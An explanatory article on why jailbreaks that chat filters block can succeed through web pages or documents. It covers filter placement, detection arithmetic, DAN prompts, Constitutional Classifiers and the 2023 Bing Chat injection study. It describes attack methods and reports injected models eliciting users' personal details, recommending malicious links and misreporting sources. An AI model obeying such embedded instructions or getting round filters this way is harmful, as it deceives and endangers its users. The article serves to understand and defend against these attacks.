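# Why jailbreak phrasing that chat filters block can work when it arrives in a document or web page

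## How a chatbot reads text and what a prompt filter checks

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add a prompt filter, a separate check that can block text. An input filter checks text before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks what the model writes, before or while the user sees it. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model break its safety rules. Filters catch much of the familiar jailbreak phrasing that users type, but the same phrasing can still work when it reaches the model through a web page or file, as researchers reported of Bing Chat in 2023.

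Such an attack is a form of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, and a count of recorded incidents would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard against it. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

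### One sequence of text

Everything a model reads to produce an answer sits in its context window, a single sequence of text. In an example from the US standards institute NIST (2025), the context begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which tell the model to be a concise financial assistant. Next come a user's question about a company's net income, the model's reply and a follow-up question about cash flow. The software also adds two documents that may help with the answer. These are external content, meaning text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Web pages, emails, files and tool results all count as external content.

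When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software appends the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the combined text, as Microsoft (2025) describes. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database cannot treat the visitor's text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they have no separate categories for data and instructions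 and only predict the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds a line to their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow that line, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to judge.

The telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a whistle into the handset could act as a command. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, after which whistling no longer worked. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives instructions and data through a single channel.

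Software wraps each part of a chatbot's context in tags that give its role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how far these tags determine the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only what the tags changed. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With correct tags, the classifier scored the reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the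 wording had more effect than the tag.

That result came from one conversation with one model, but the researchers found the same pattern for other roles and models. They also measured this confusion in 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. A developer therefore cannot rely on the labels to show the model which parts are commands.

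### Who writes the attack, and whom it harms

Jailbreaks usually come from the user, who wants the forbidden answer. Any harm tends to fall on people outside the conversation or on the company whose model produced the answer. Direct prompt injection is text that the user types to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a shop's assistant reveal its confidential system prompt. In this case, the harm is likely to fall on the developer.

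In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in external content, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the model's user. That user may have asked only for a summary of an email.

Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. Jailbreaking targets the safety measures inside the model and does not require this combination. The distinction helps programmers see whose design is at fault, but some attacks fit both categories. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the primary user does, yet also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that third parties use for indirect injection. Microsoft's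 documentation for Prompt Shields, its filter for such attacks, lists the same four classes of jailbreak phrasing for both user prompts and documents.

"Jailbreak" describes what a text is for, and "indirect" describes how it reached the model, so a jailbreak in a web page is also an indirect injection. Many indirect injections contain no jailbreak phrasing. In Microsoft's example, a document contains a request to publish a post on the company blog announcing a security breach. The same request might be proper in a message from the head of communications. It doesn't mention rules or restrictions, so a filter that checks only for jailbreak phrasing would miss it.

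### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a hotel's web page and email a summary to a colleague. The table lists the steps a typical product takes to handle this request. The order of the later steps varies between products, and an agent may repeat some steps several times.

| Step | What happens | Check that can sit here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends the request | Input filter on the user's message |
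| 2 | The software fetches the hotel's page | Separate check on external content |
| 3 | The model reads the context window and writes | None outside the model; its training has to cope |
| 4 | The model's summary comes out | Output filter |
| 5 | The software sends the email | Limits on tools, or the user's approval |

Even an excellent filter can't check the hotel's page if it runs only at step 1, because the page is not yet in the system. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the manual for the company's filtering toolkit, explains that input checks run when the user's message arrives, and retrieval checks run after the software has fetched its documents. A passed input check therefore doesn't show that the documents are safe. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common kinds. If developers use only those two, step 2 is unchecked.

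An output filter gives some protection because it checks the model's answer, regardless of where the instructions behind it came from. If a hostile page makes the model write something violent, a filter for violent text may catch it. But the page might instead make the model praise the hotel and leave out the complaints, which such a filter would not detect.

Checks can be firmer at the last step, where a bad answer becomes a harmful action. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft an email, but Microsoft requires the user to approve the text and send it. However, checks on single actions can miss an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which someone altered the description of a tool that an agent used. The agent then used an approved tool, queried a database with its user's own permissions and contacted a server on the approved list.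 Each action was legitimate on its own, and the agent could not tell its owner's instruction from the one the attacker had inserted.

### Did the filter read it, did it recognise it, did the model obey?

When people say "the filter failed" after an attack gets through, they may mean that no filter checked the text, or that a filter checked it but didn't recognise it as an attack. Whether the model followed the attack's instructions is a separate question.

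If a product blocks a typed jailbreak, an observer learns that the filter checked the text and detected the attack, but not whether the model would have followed it. If the same words succeed from a web page, the model followed them, but the observer can't tell whether a filter missed the attack or never checked the page. When an attack fails, a filter may have stopped it, or the model may have ignored an instruction that every filter let through. A filter can also detect an attack without blocking it. For example, developers can set Microsoft's Prompt Shields to report an attack but let the text through.

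Some simple arithmetic shows how the first two questions combine. The figures here are an illustration and describe no real product. Suppose a filter reads a share c of the text on some channel, such as web pages, and detects a share d of the attacks in what it reads. It then stops c × d of the attacks, and the share that gets past is

1 − c × d.

If a filter detects 95% of the attacks in the text it checks, 5% get past when it checks everything. When it checks only 60% of the text, 43% get past (1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43). Raising the detection rate to 99% lowers that only to about 41%, whereas keeping the original filter and checking 90% of the text lowers it to 14.5%. If the filter checks none of the text, every attack gets past, whatever the detection rate.

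A developer can reach c = 0 through an ordinary setting. In an example from Microsoft's guide to guardrails in its Foundry platform, an agent has a violence filter on the user's input and the final output but not on its tools, so no filter checks tool results for violence.

The formula assumes that attacks are spread evenly across the text the filter checks and the text it skips. An attacker who learns which text is skipped can put every attack there, which makes c effectively zero for that attacker. The third question adds another factor. If the model follows one in ten of the attacks that reach it, 43% getting past the filter becomes 4.3% succeeding, but only if the two defences fail independently, which they may not. NIST warns that detection systems built on language models can share failures with the models they monitor. In that case, the attacks the filter misses are also the ones the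 model is more likely to follow.

### Three rates

The d in the formula is the share of attacks that the filter flags, called its detection rate or true positive rate. Any published figure depends on which attacks the testers used, so a filter can score well on known phrasings and poorly on new ones. David C cautions against relying on blocked phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

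A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate (false positive rate), the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, because a filter that flagged everything would detect every attack. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, a company's assistant reads a million documents a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The filter flags 95 hostile documents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For customers with too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests logging instead of blocking, or exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Exempting a source sets c to zero for it, which is reasonable only as long as nobody hostile can add text to it.

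The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on what the testers count as the goal. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the file away. The testers counted an attack as a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Plain injections of this kind succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, on which they succeeded 26% of the time.

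Some studies instead report the share of targets compromised within a stated number of attempts, which can be very different from the success rate per attempt for the same system. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Attackers can also revise the text in response to the defence it faces, which is called an adaptive attack. Ye and colleagues cite earlier tests in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

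## Do Anything Now and the other jailbreak phrasing that filters catch

The best-known jailbreak of ChatGPT's first year told the chatbot to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an assistant without rules. The prompt repeatedly stated that the policies of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, did not apply. The most typical version also said the character would lose points for refusing, and told it to make up an answer when it had none. DAN prompts had lost most of their effect on ChatGPT by the end of 2023, but filters still look for the features that made them recognisable.

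### How DAN spread and how well it worked

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by linking those with similar spelling. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. The DAN family was the earliest of the large ones and spread the most widely. Its first prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear in other Reddit groups and on Discord about a month later. Websites usually came last, on average 23 days behind.

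Most of these jailbreaks came from amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, though 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. Heavy copying helps defenders, because a defender who has collected one copy of a popular jailbreak has a fair chance of recognising the next copy. Some Discord users apparently saw this risk and asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites.

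Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred models from answering. They asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 test cases. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, the jailbreaks got an answer 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one did so 99.8% of the time. The average overstates their effect, because the model already answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those on political lobbying. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% with no jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best.

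On the November 2023 version, the average success rate fell to 10.3% and the best prompt's to 47.7%. The rate for the same questions with no jailbreak hardly changed, so OpenAI had probably targeted the jailbreak text rather than the handling of the questions. The new version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when an old jailbreak surrounded the sum, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The safeguard was much weaker against reworded prompts. Automatic paraphrasing raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 86%.

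### Four classes of phrasing and their signals

Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields sorts jailbreak phrasing into role-play, made-up conversation, encoding and attempts to change the rules. DAN involves at least role-play and an attempt to change the rules.

An attempt to change the rules asks the model to ignore its instructions or to become a new assistant that has none. It stands out because it mentions the assistant's own rules, which people who want a recipe or a contract summary rarely do. Some innocent messages use similar wording, such as when a user changes their mind and tells the assistant to forget the last request.

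In the role-play class, the user gives the model a persona that lacks the usual limits. Microsoft also includes text that assigns the system human qualities such as emotions and opinions. A persona alone is a weak sign of a jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests to play a character in a game or story. DAN differs because it combines a character with a claim that the rules don't bind it. A filter has to detect that combination, or it will block many people who are writing fiction or playing games.

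A user can attempt a jailbreak by writing several turns of made-up conversation into a single message, which the model may treat as part of the real exchange. A filter can look for speaker labels and changes of voice within the message. But a chat log pasted in for a summary has the same structure, so the filter also needs to judge what the turns contain.

In an encoding attack, the attacker asks the model to read or write text in a cipher or some other altered form. Such text is statistically unlike ordinary prose, so a filter can often detect it even when it can't decode it. Blocking all encoded text would inconvenience programmers, who routinely work with encoded data.

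### Why the phrasing works on models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can turn these into competing objectives. DAN surrounds the forbidden question with dense instructions on how to play the part, which a model trained to follow instructions tends to follow. DAN also has the model begin its answer in character. The model has learned to produce likely continuations, and a sudden refusal is an unlikely one after such an opening.

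Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by adding instructions about the form of the answer that looked harmless but were hard to reconcile with a refusal. GPT-4 then answered questions it had refused before. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced these instructions with neutral or opposite ones, so it depended on the content of the added text and not only on its length.

Mismatched generalization occurs because a model learns to read from a much larger and more varied set of text than its safety training covers. A large model may learn a common encoding without being trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. It can then understand such a request without applying what it learned about refusing. Made-up conversation doesn't fit neatly under either cause, and the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured probably explains it better.

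Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tried, including all 32 from the companies' own safety tests. An explanation that leads to new working attacks is more credible than one fitted to old attacks, but there may be other causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization, based on attacks that combine techniques the defences could handle individually.

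The success rates from 2023 are for models that companies have long since replaced. The paper's argument that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects remains more relevant. If the model can read something that the filter can't, an attacker can use it to get instructions past the filter.

### How filters recognise a jailbreak

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases or patterns. It takes almost no computing power to run, and its operator can see exactly why it blocked a message. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, call such rules brittle, which matches David C's warning about rewording. The rules also can't distinguish using a phrase from quoting it. A student who asks what DAN was would set off a filter that searches for the name.

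Similarity search is less affected by changes in wording. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The filter compares a new prompt's embedding with those of known jailbreaks and flags the prompt if the match is close enough.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a detector around this idea. It scores a prompt by its three closest matches in a store of known jailbreaks. If none is close, the detector compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies gathered automatically from research papers. A second component checks the model's reply, and when it catches a jailbreak that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to the store. In a test that started without the stored material, the detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 hostile prompts.

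With a full store and ChatGLM3-6B as the target model, the detector flagged 93.1% of jailbreaks from the prompt alone and 93.9% with the check on replies included. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 72.0% overall, and OpenAI's moderation tool 39.6%. Meta's smaller Prompt Guard, which reads only prompts, reached 53.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI's tool, which looks for harmful content such as hate and violence, whether or not anyone is attempting a jailbreak.

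Results for single attacks varied much more. The new detector caught every example of two old fixed templates, 87.5% of a varied set of jailbreaks collected from real users, and between 70% and 77% of attacks from a method that keeps revising its prompt based on the target's answers. One would expect this order from a system that relies on resemblance to earlier attacks. On one common encoding, Llama Guard 4 caught every example, the new detector caught 98%, and OpenAI's tool and Prompt Guard caught none. Wei and colleagues had warned about this difference in the ability to read encoded text.

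Chang and colleagues chose three older target models with weak protection so that any improvement would come from the filter. This makes sense for comparing filters, but it doesn't show how much protection the detector would add to a current model. ChatGPT generated the test's 1,000 harmless prompts, some of them role-play. The detector's weighted F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, was 0.958 out of 1, but real users write stranger prompts than a chatbot does when asked for safe examples.

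Developers train a classifier on many examples labelled harmful or harmless, so it doesn't need to search a store of known attacks. The classifier gives new text a score, and developers choose the score at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The classifier can recognise wording that wasn't in its training examples if those examples were similar enough. Shen and colleagues found that three filters from 2023 cut the average jailbreak's success on GPT-3.5 by only 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points, and suspected that the filters' training data was too limited.

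A filter can also look at the protected model's internal activity. Kadali and Papalexakis recorded this activity layer by layer for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, compressed it into a few numbers per prompt, and trained a small classifier to separate the two groups. They used the classifier to find the layers where the difference was strongest and made the model skip those layers while answering. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

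The test model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had lost its safety training, so every block could be attributed to the method. Disturbing 6% of harmless requests would still be far too much for a product with millions of users. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published defence against jailbreaks that users type comes from Anthropic and now combines a trained classifier with signals from inside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules that allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain restricted chemicals. It then used the rules to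 generate many artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

These classifiers mainly cover dangerous subject matter, above all chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover a DAN prompt that ends in a request for a rude joke, or an instruction to forward somebody's email, wherever it comes from. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are similarly limited and are not designed to stop users from extracting the system prompt. The figures below therefore describe a narrow and very dangerous class of requests, and would not apply to an ordinary prompt injection.

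Anthropic reported that the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In its announcement of the same title (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public contest against the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

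In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the remaining weakness to keeping the two checks separate. An answer can look harmless without its question, and the output classifier did not have access to the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation as the model generates it. Paid testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

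The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the researchers first ran a check that used less compute, and passed only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reuses the activity already inside the model. For each token, it calculates

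p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of internal activations at that point, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. On one example model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe scores an answer before it is complete, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If the training treated every token of a harmful answer as harmful, the probe would give high scores to ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not get a whole conversation flagged. In operation, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then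 combined the two scores in nearly equal parts. The combination did better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
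| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system's compute overhead has clearly fallen, and Anthropic now puts it at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run one of its large models. The drop in refusals depends on the comparison. The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, 87% less than the original's 0.38%. But that is only about a third less than the old design as the researchers rebuilt it for these tests, and slightly more than the two intermediate versions.

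The gain in robustness is harder to judge because the last row of the table is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The old design's rate would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming every attempt has the same small chance of success. The final system is probably better than the old pair, but the test is too small to measure how much better.

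No participant in the paid tests found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside that programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Later in the year, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of its attempts past the deployed biology classifier on three Claude models, with little loss in the quality of the answers. Casual users lack the resources for such an attack, but a low rate of discovery by human testers is evidently a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker can do.

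### Harmless requests and the safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary will still reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

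At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, so users still got some answer. By August it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but professional work in fields such as virology still does not. Since the classifier still blocks most of what it should, a reduction of that size suggests that crude rules caused much of the original blocking, and that Anthropic could have avoided it with more time.

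Filters that sit outside the model also complicate any claim to have jailbroken it. Days after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that it had been "liberated" and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that the hacker had only got the model past its own refusals, which left the separate classifiers in place, and that the answers contained nothing dangerous that wasn't already public. The company was judging its own product, but the distinction is sound, because persuading a model to play DAN doesn't switch off a classifier that reads the conversation independently.

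Some misuse gets past every filter, so Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude after each reply whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A 1% rate would be intolerable in a filter that blocks people, but here a false alarm only adds to the reviewers' work. The researchers treated a stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, so the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

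## Bing Chat in 2023: blocked in the chat, obeyed from a web page

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 as part of a new version of its search engine. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web before it answered. That spring, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) reported that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed a jailbreak that came from a web page. The finding takes up one line and a footnote, and the paper contains no systematic test of Microsoft's filters. Most of the paper is about what an attacker could do with indirect prompt injection, a term the researchers introduced.

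### From mock applications to the real product

The project began before the researchers could use Bing Chat. In mid-February, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the German security company sequire technology took their idea to CISPA, an information security research centre in the same region. According to *Successful cooperation between CISPA researchers and IT company sequire technology* (Koltermann, 2023), the group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week.

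For these experiments, the group built a mock chat application on an older OpenAI model. It had tools for searching the web, reading the open page, handling email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. Each tool returned material the researchers had prepared, so the application never accessed a real website. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the researchers, described a typical test in CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023). A user asked about Albert Einstein, the application fetched a doctored copy of his Wikipedia page, and the model started talking like a pirate because the page contained an instruction to do so. The paper's original abstract, reprinted on 7 March in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), mentions only synthetic applications of this kind.

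The mock applications showed that a model would follow instructions in material it had fetched. They could not show how commercial filters would handle those instructions, because companies rarely disclose how their filters work and the researchers had none to copy.

Once the researchers had access to Bing Chat, they used a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that let users open Bing Chat in a sidebar and allow it to read the page they were on. They wrote test pages containing instructions hidden from human readers and opened them in Edge. They saved the pages on their own computers so that nobody else could come across them.

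The user didn't have to ask about the page for the instructions to take effect. In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Greshake said that Bing read part of the open tab when a sidebar conversation began. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans, job and pen name, and later used the name to persuade the user to follow a link. The injected text contained the goal and an instruction not to raise suspicion, but the model generated the topics and the flattery itself.

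### What Bing blocked and what it let through

Bing ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak into the chat, but Greshake and colleagues write that the model "succumbs to it" when the jailbreak comes from a web page. If the model then started an answer that clearly broke the rules, such as one about making a bomb, the answer disappeared while the model was still writing it. But when the user asked further questions, the model stayed in the character that the page had given it.

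The block on typed jailbreaks was probably patchy. In February, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu typed a prompt that made Bing Chat reveal its system prompt. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the prompt had stopped working by that Friday, and Liu suspected only a slight change to a content filter. In early March, Vice still had the impression that Microsoft hadn't fixed typed jailbreaks. Greshake and colleagues describe a later moment in their footnote, and they don't say how many jailbreaks the block covered. A filter that caught the prompts people were sharing at the time but missed new wording would fit all three accounts and resemble the safeguard that Shen and colleagues found on ChatGPT later that year.

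The page test shows that the model obeyed the jailbreak without any check stopping it first, but not whether a filter read the text or recognised it. When the jailbreak was typed into the chat, some check evidently did both.

The vanishing answer is evidence of an output filter that ran while the model wrote. The filter removed the bomb answer even though nothing had blocked the jailbreak that led to it. But the user could read whatever appeared before the filter acted, and a question about somebody's job would not have triggered the filter because it looks like small talk.

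### Why the character outlasted the deleted answer

Deleting an answer from the screen does not remove the text that caused it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that whenever a user entered a prompt, the software sent the model that prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt, which Microsoft called the "metaprompt". The model read all of this from the start for each answer.

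Suppose a web page contains an instruction for the model to play an unrestricted character. The user asks a forbidden question, the model answers in character, and the output filter deletes the answer. The user then asks something harmless. The software assembles a new context, and if the page's text is still in it, the model follows the same instruction and answers in character again. The filter doesn't delete this answer because it breaks no rule.

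The model's own earlier answers may also have kept the behaviour going. In one test, the researchers had a page instruct Bing Chat to deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. Later in the conversation, Bing Chat misreported an article that it summarised correctly in a conversation without the injection. The researchers couldn't tell whether the original instruction caused this or the model was following the pattern of its previous answers. If those answers contributed, removing the page from the context would not have been enough to stop the behaviour. Consistent with this, Greshake told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user had both cleared the conversation and closed the page.

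Ending a session is therefore a much stronger response than deleting an answer, because it also discards the conversation. Bing ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but only deleted the answer when its own output was forbidden. If it had ended the session in both cases, the character would have disappeared too, at least until the user started a new chat with the same page open. Microsoft did limit the number of turns in a conversation, which could have cut an injection short, but it set the limit because very long chats had become repetitive or strange in tone.

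### What an injected instruction could do

Most of the harms in the paper involve no forbidden subject matter. On Bing Chat, the researchers got the model to try to extract personal details, promote a fake gift card, recommend a malicious link as a browser update, summarise search results wrongly, slant political answers, avoid a named newspaper and deny a historical fact. They also made it slow or useless by giving it pointless work. Their mock applications had email and memory, which made further attacks possible. One forwarded an attack to the user's contacts, another fetched new instructions from an attacker's server, and a third stored an attack in its notes and read it back in a later session. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, also worked, but much less reliably inside larger projects.

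Wrong summaries are the hardest case for a filter. The researchers produced them by putting jailbreak phrasing on the page, so a good check of the page might have caught the attack. An output filter would have received only a fluent summary with a citation, and could have found the error only by comparing the summary with its source.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Hackaday (2023) thought the Bing attack was "maybe not very threatening", because the user already had to be on a compromised website. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review in *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) that he expected connecting chatbots to the internet to be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. Hackaday's point is fair about the experiment, in which the researchers opened their own pages, but it is less reassuring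 in general because an attacker doesn't need to control a whole site. Greshake noted that a comment on somebody else's platform would be enough, and people routinely visit pages with comments from strangers.

### Did Bing leave web pages unfiltered?

The researchers attributed this to filtering that Bing Chat "seems to employ" on its input and output without considering external content. In the earlier formula, this means that c, the share of text that the input filter read, was zero for web pages.

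Microsoft's description mostly supports this. In April 2023, the company wrote that its classifiers flagged potentially harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated responses. It did not mention the text of an open web page. A flag could lead Bing to withhold the generated answer, which matches what the researchers saw with the bomb question.

The next sentence of the same document mentions classifiers and content filters that "apply to all search results", so Bing did check some external content. Judging by Microsoft's examples, which include violence, hate speech and self-harm, these checks were for harmful subject matter. A page that told the model to become a different assistant might contain none of that and pass. In that case, the page would have been checked for the wrong thing, and c would not have been zero after all.

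The test also can't show how Bing would have treated a page it found by searching. The researchers' pages were local files, so they had never been search results and would have skipped any check on those results. *Not what you've signed up for* argues that injections in search results would work too, citing people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal websites. The claim is plausible, but this evidence for it is anecdotal.

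The paper doesn't rule out that the model itself may have ended the chat when it detected a jailbreak from the user, with no separate input filter involved. The contrast would then come from the model responding more cautiously to the user's words than to the page's. But a model can't take back text it has already produced, so the output filter that made answers vanish must have been separate. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked the typed jailbreaks. Microsoft had not published the full workings of the product, and the researchers treated it as a black box.

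A fair test of the paper's explanation would count how often the same jailbreaks work when typed into the chat and when placed on web pages, over many trials. The paper reports no such count and links to one example of a blocked prompt. Some of the difference could therefore come from wording, because the chat filter might also have missed some of the jailbreaks that worked from a web page.

The researchers gave no success rates for their Bing attacks. They considered these hard to measure in a live conversation, where the result depends on what the user asks and whether the deception holds up over several turns. They reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little care was needed. Frequent first-attempt successes would be very unlikely if the success rate were only a few percent, but they don't show whether an attack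 works half the time or nearly always.

The result also reflects Bing Chat at the time of the test. Microsoft wrote that it was changing the new Bing daily during the preview, and the researchers warned that their results might not be exactly reproducible.

The paper's explanation is still the most likely one for the Bing sidebar in spring 2023. A single ordinary design choice would explain why Bing blocked typed prompts, obeyed instructions on the page and deleted some of its answers, and this is consistent with Microsoft's list of what its classifiers checked. We have less reason to apply the explanation to Bing's search results. When it generalises, the paper says only that "some of today's systems" did not apply input filters to retrieved text.

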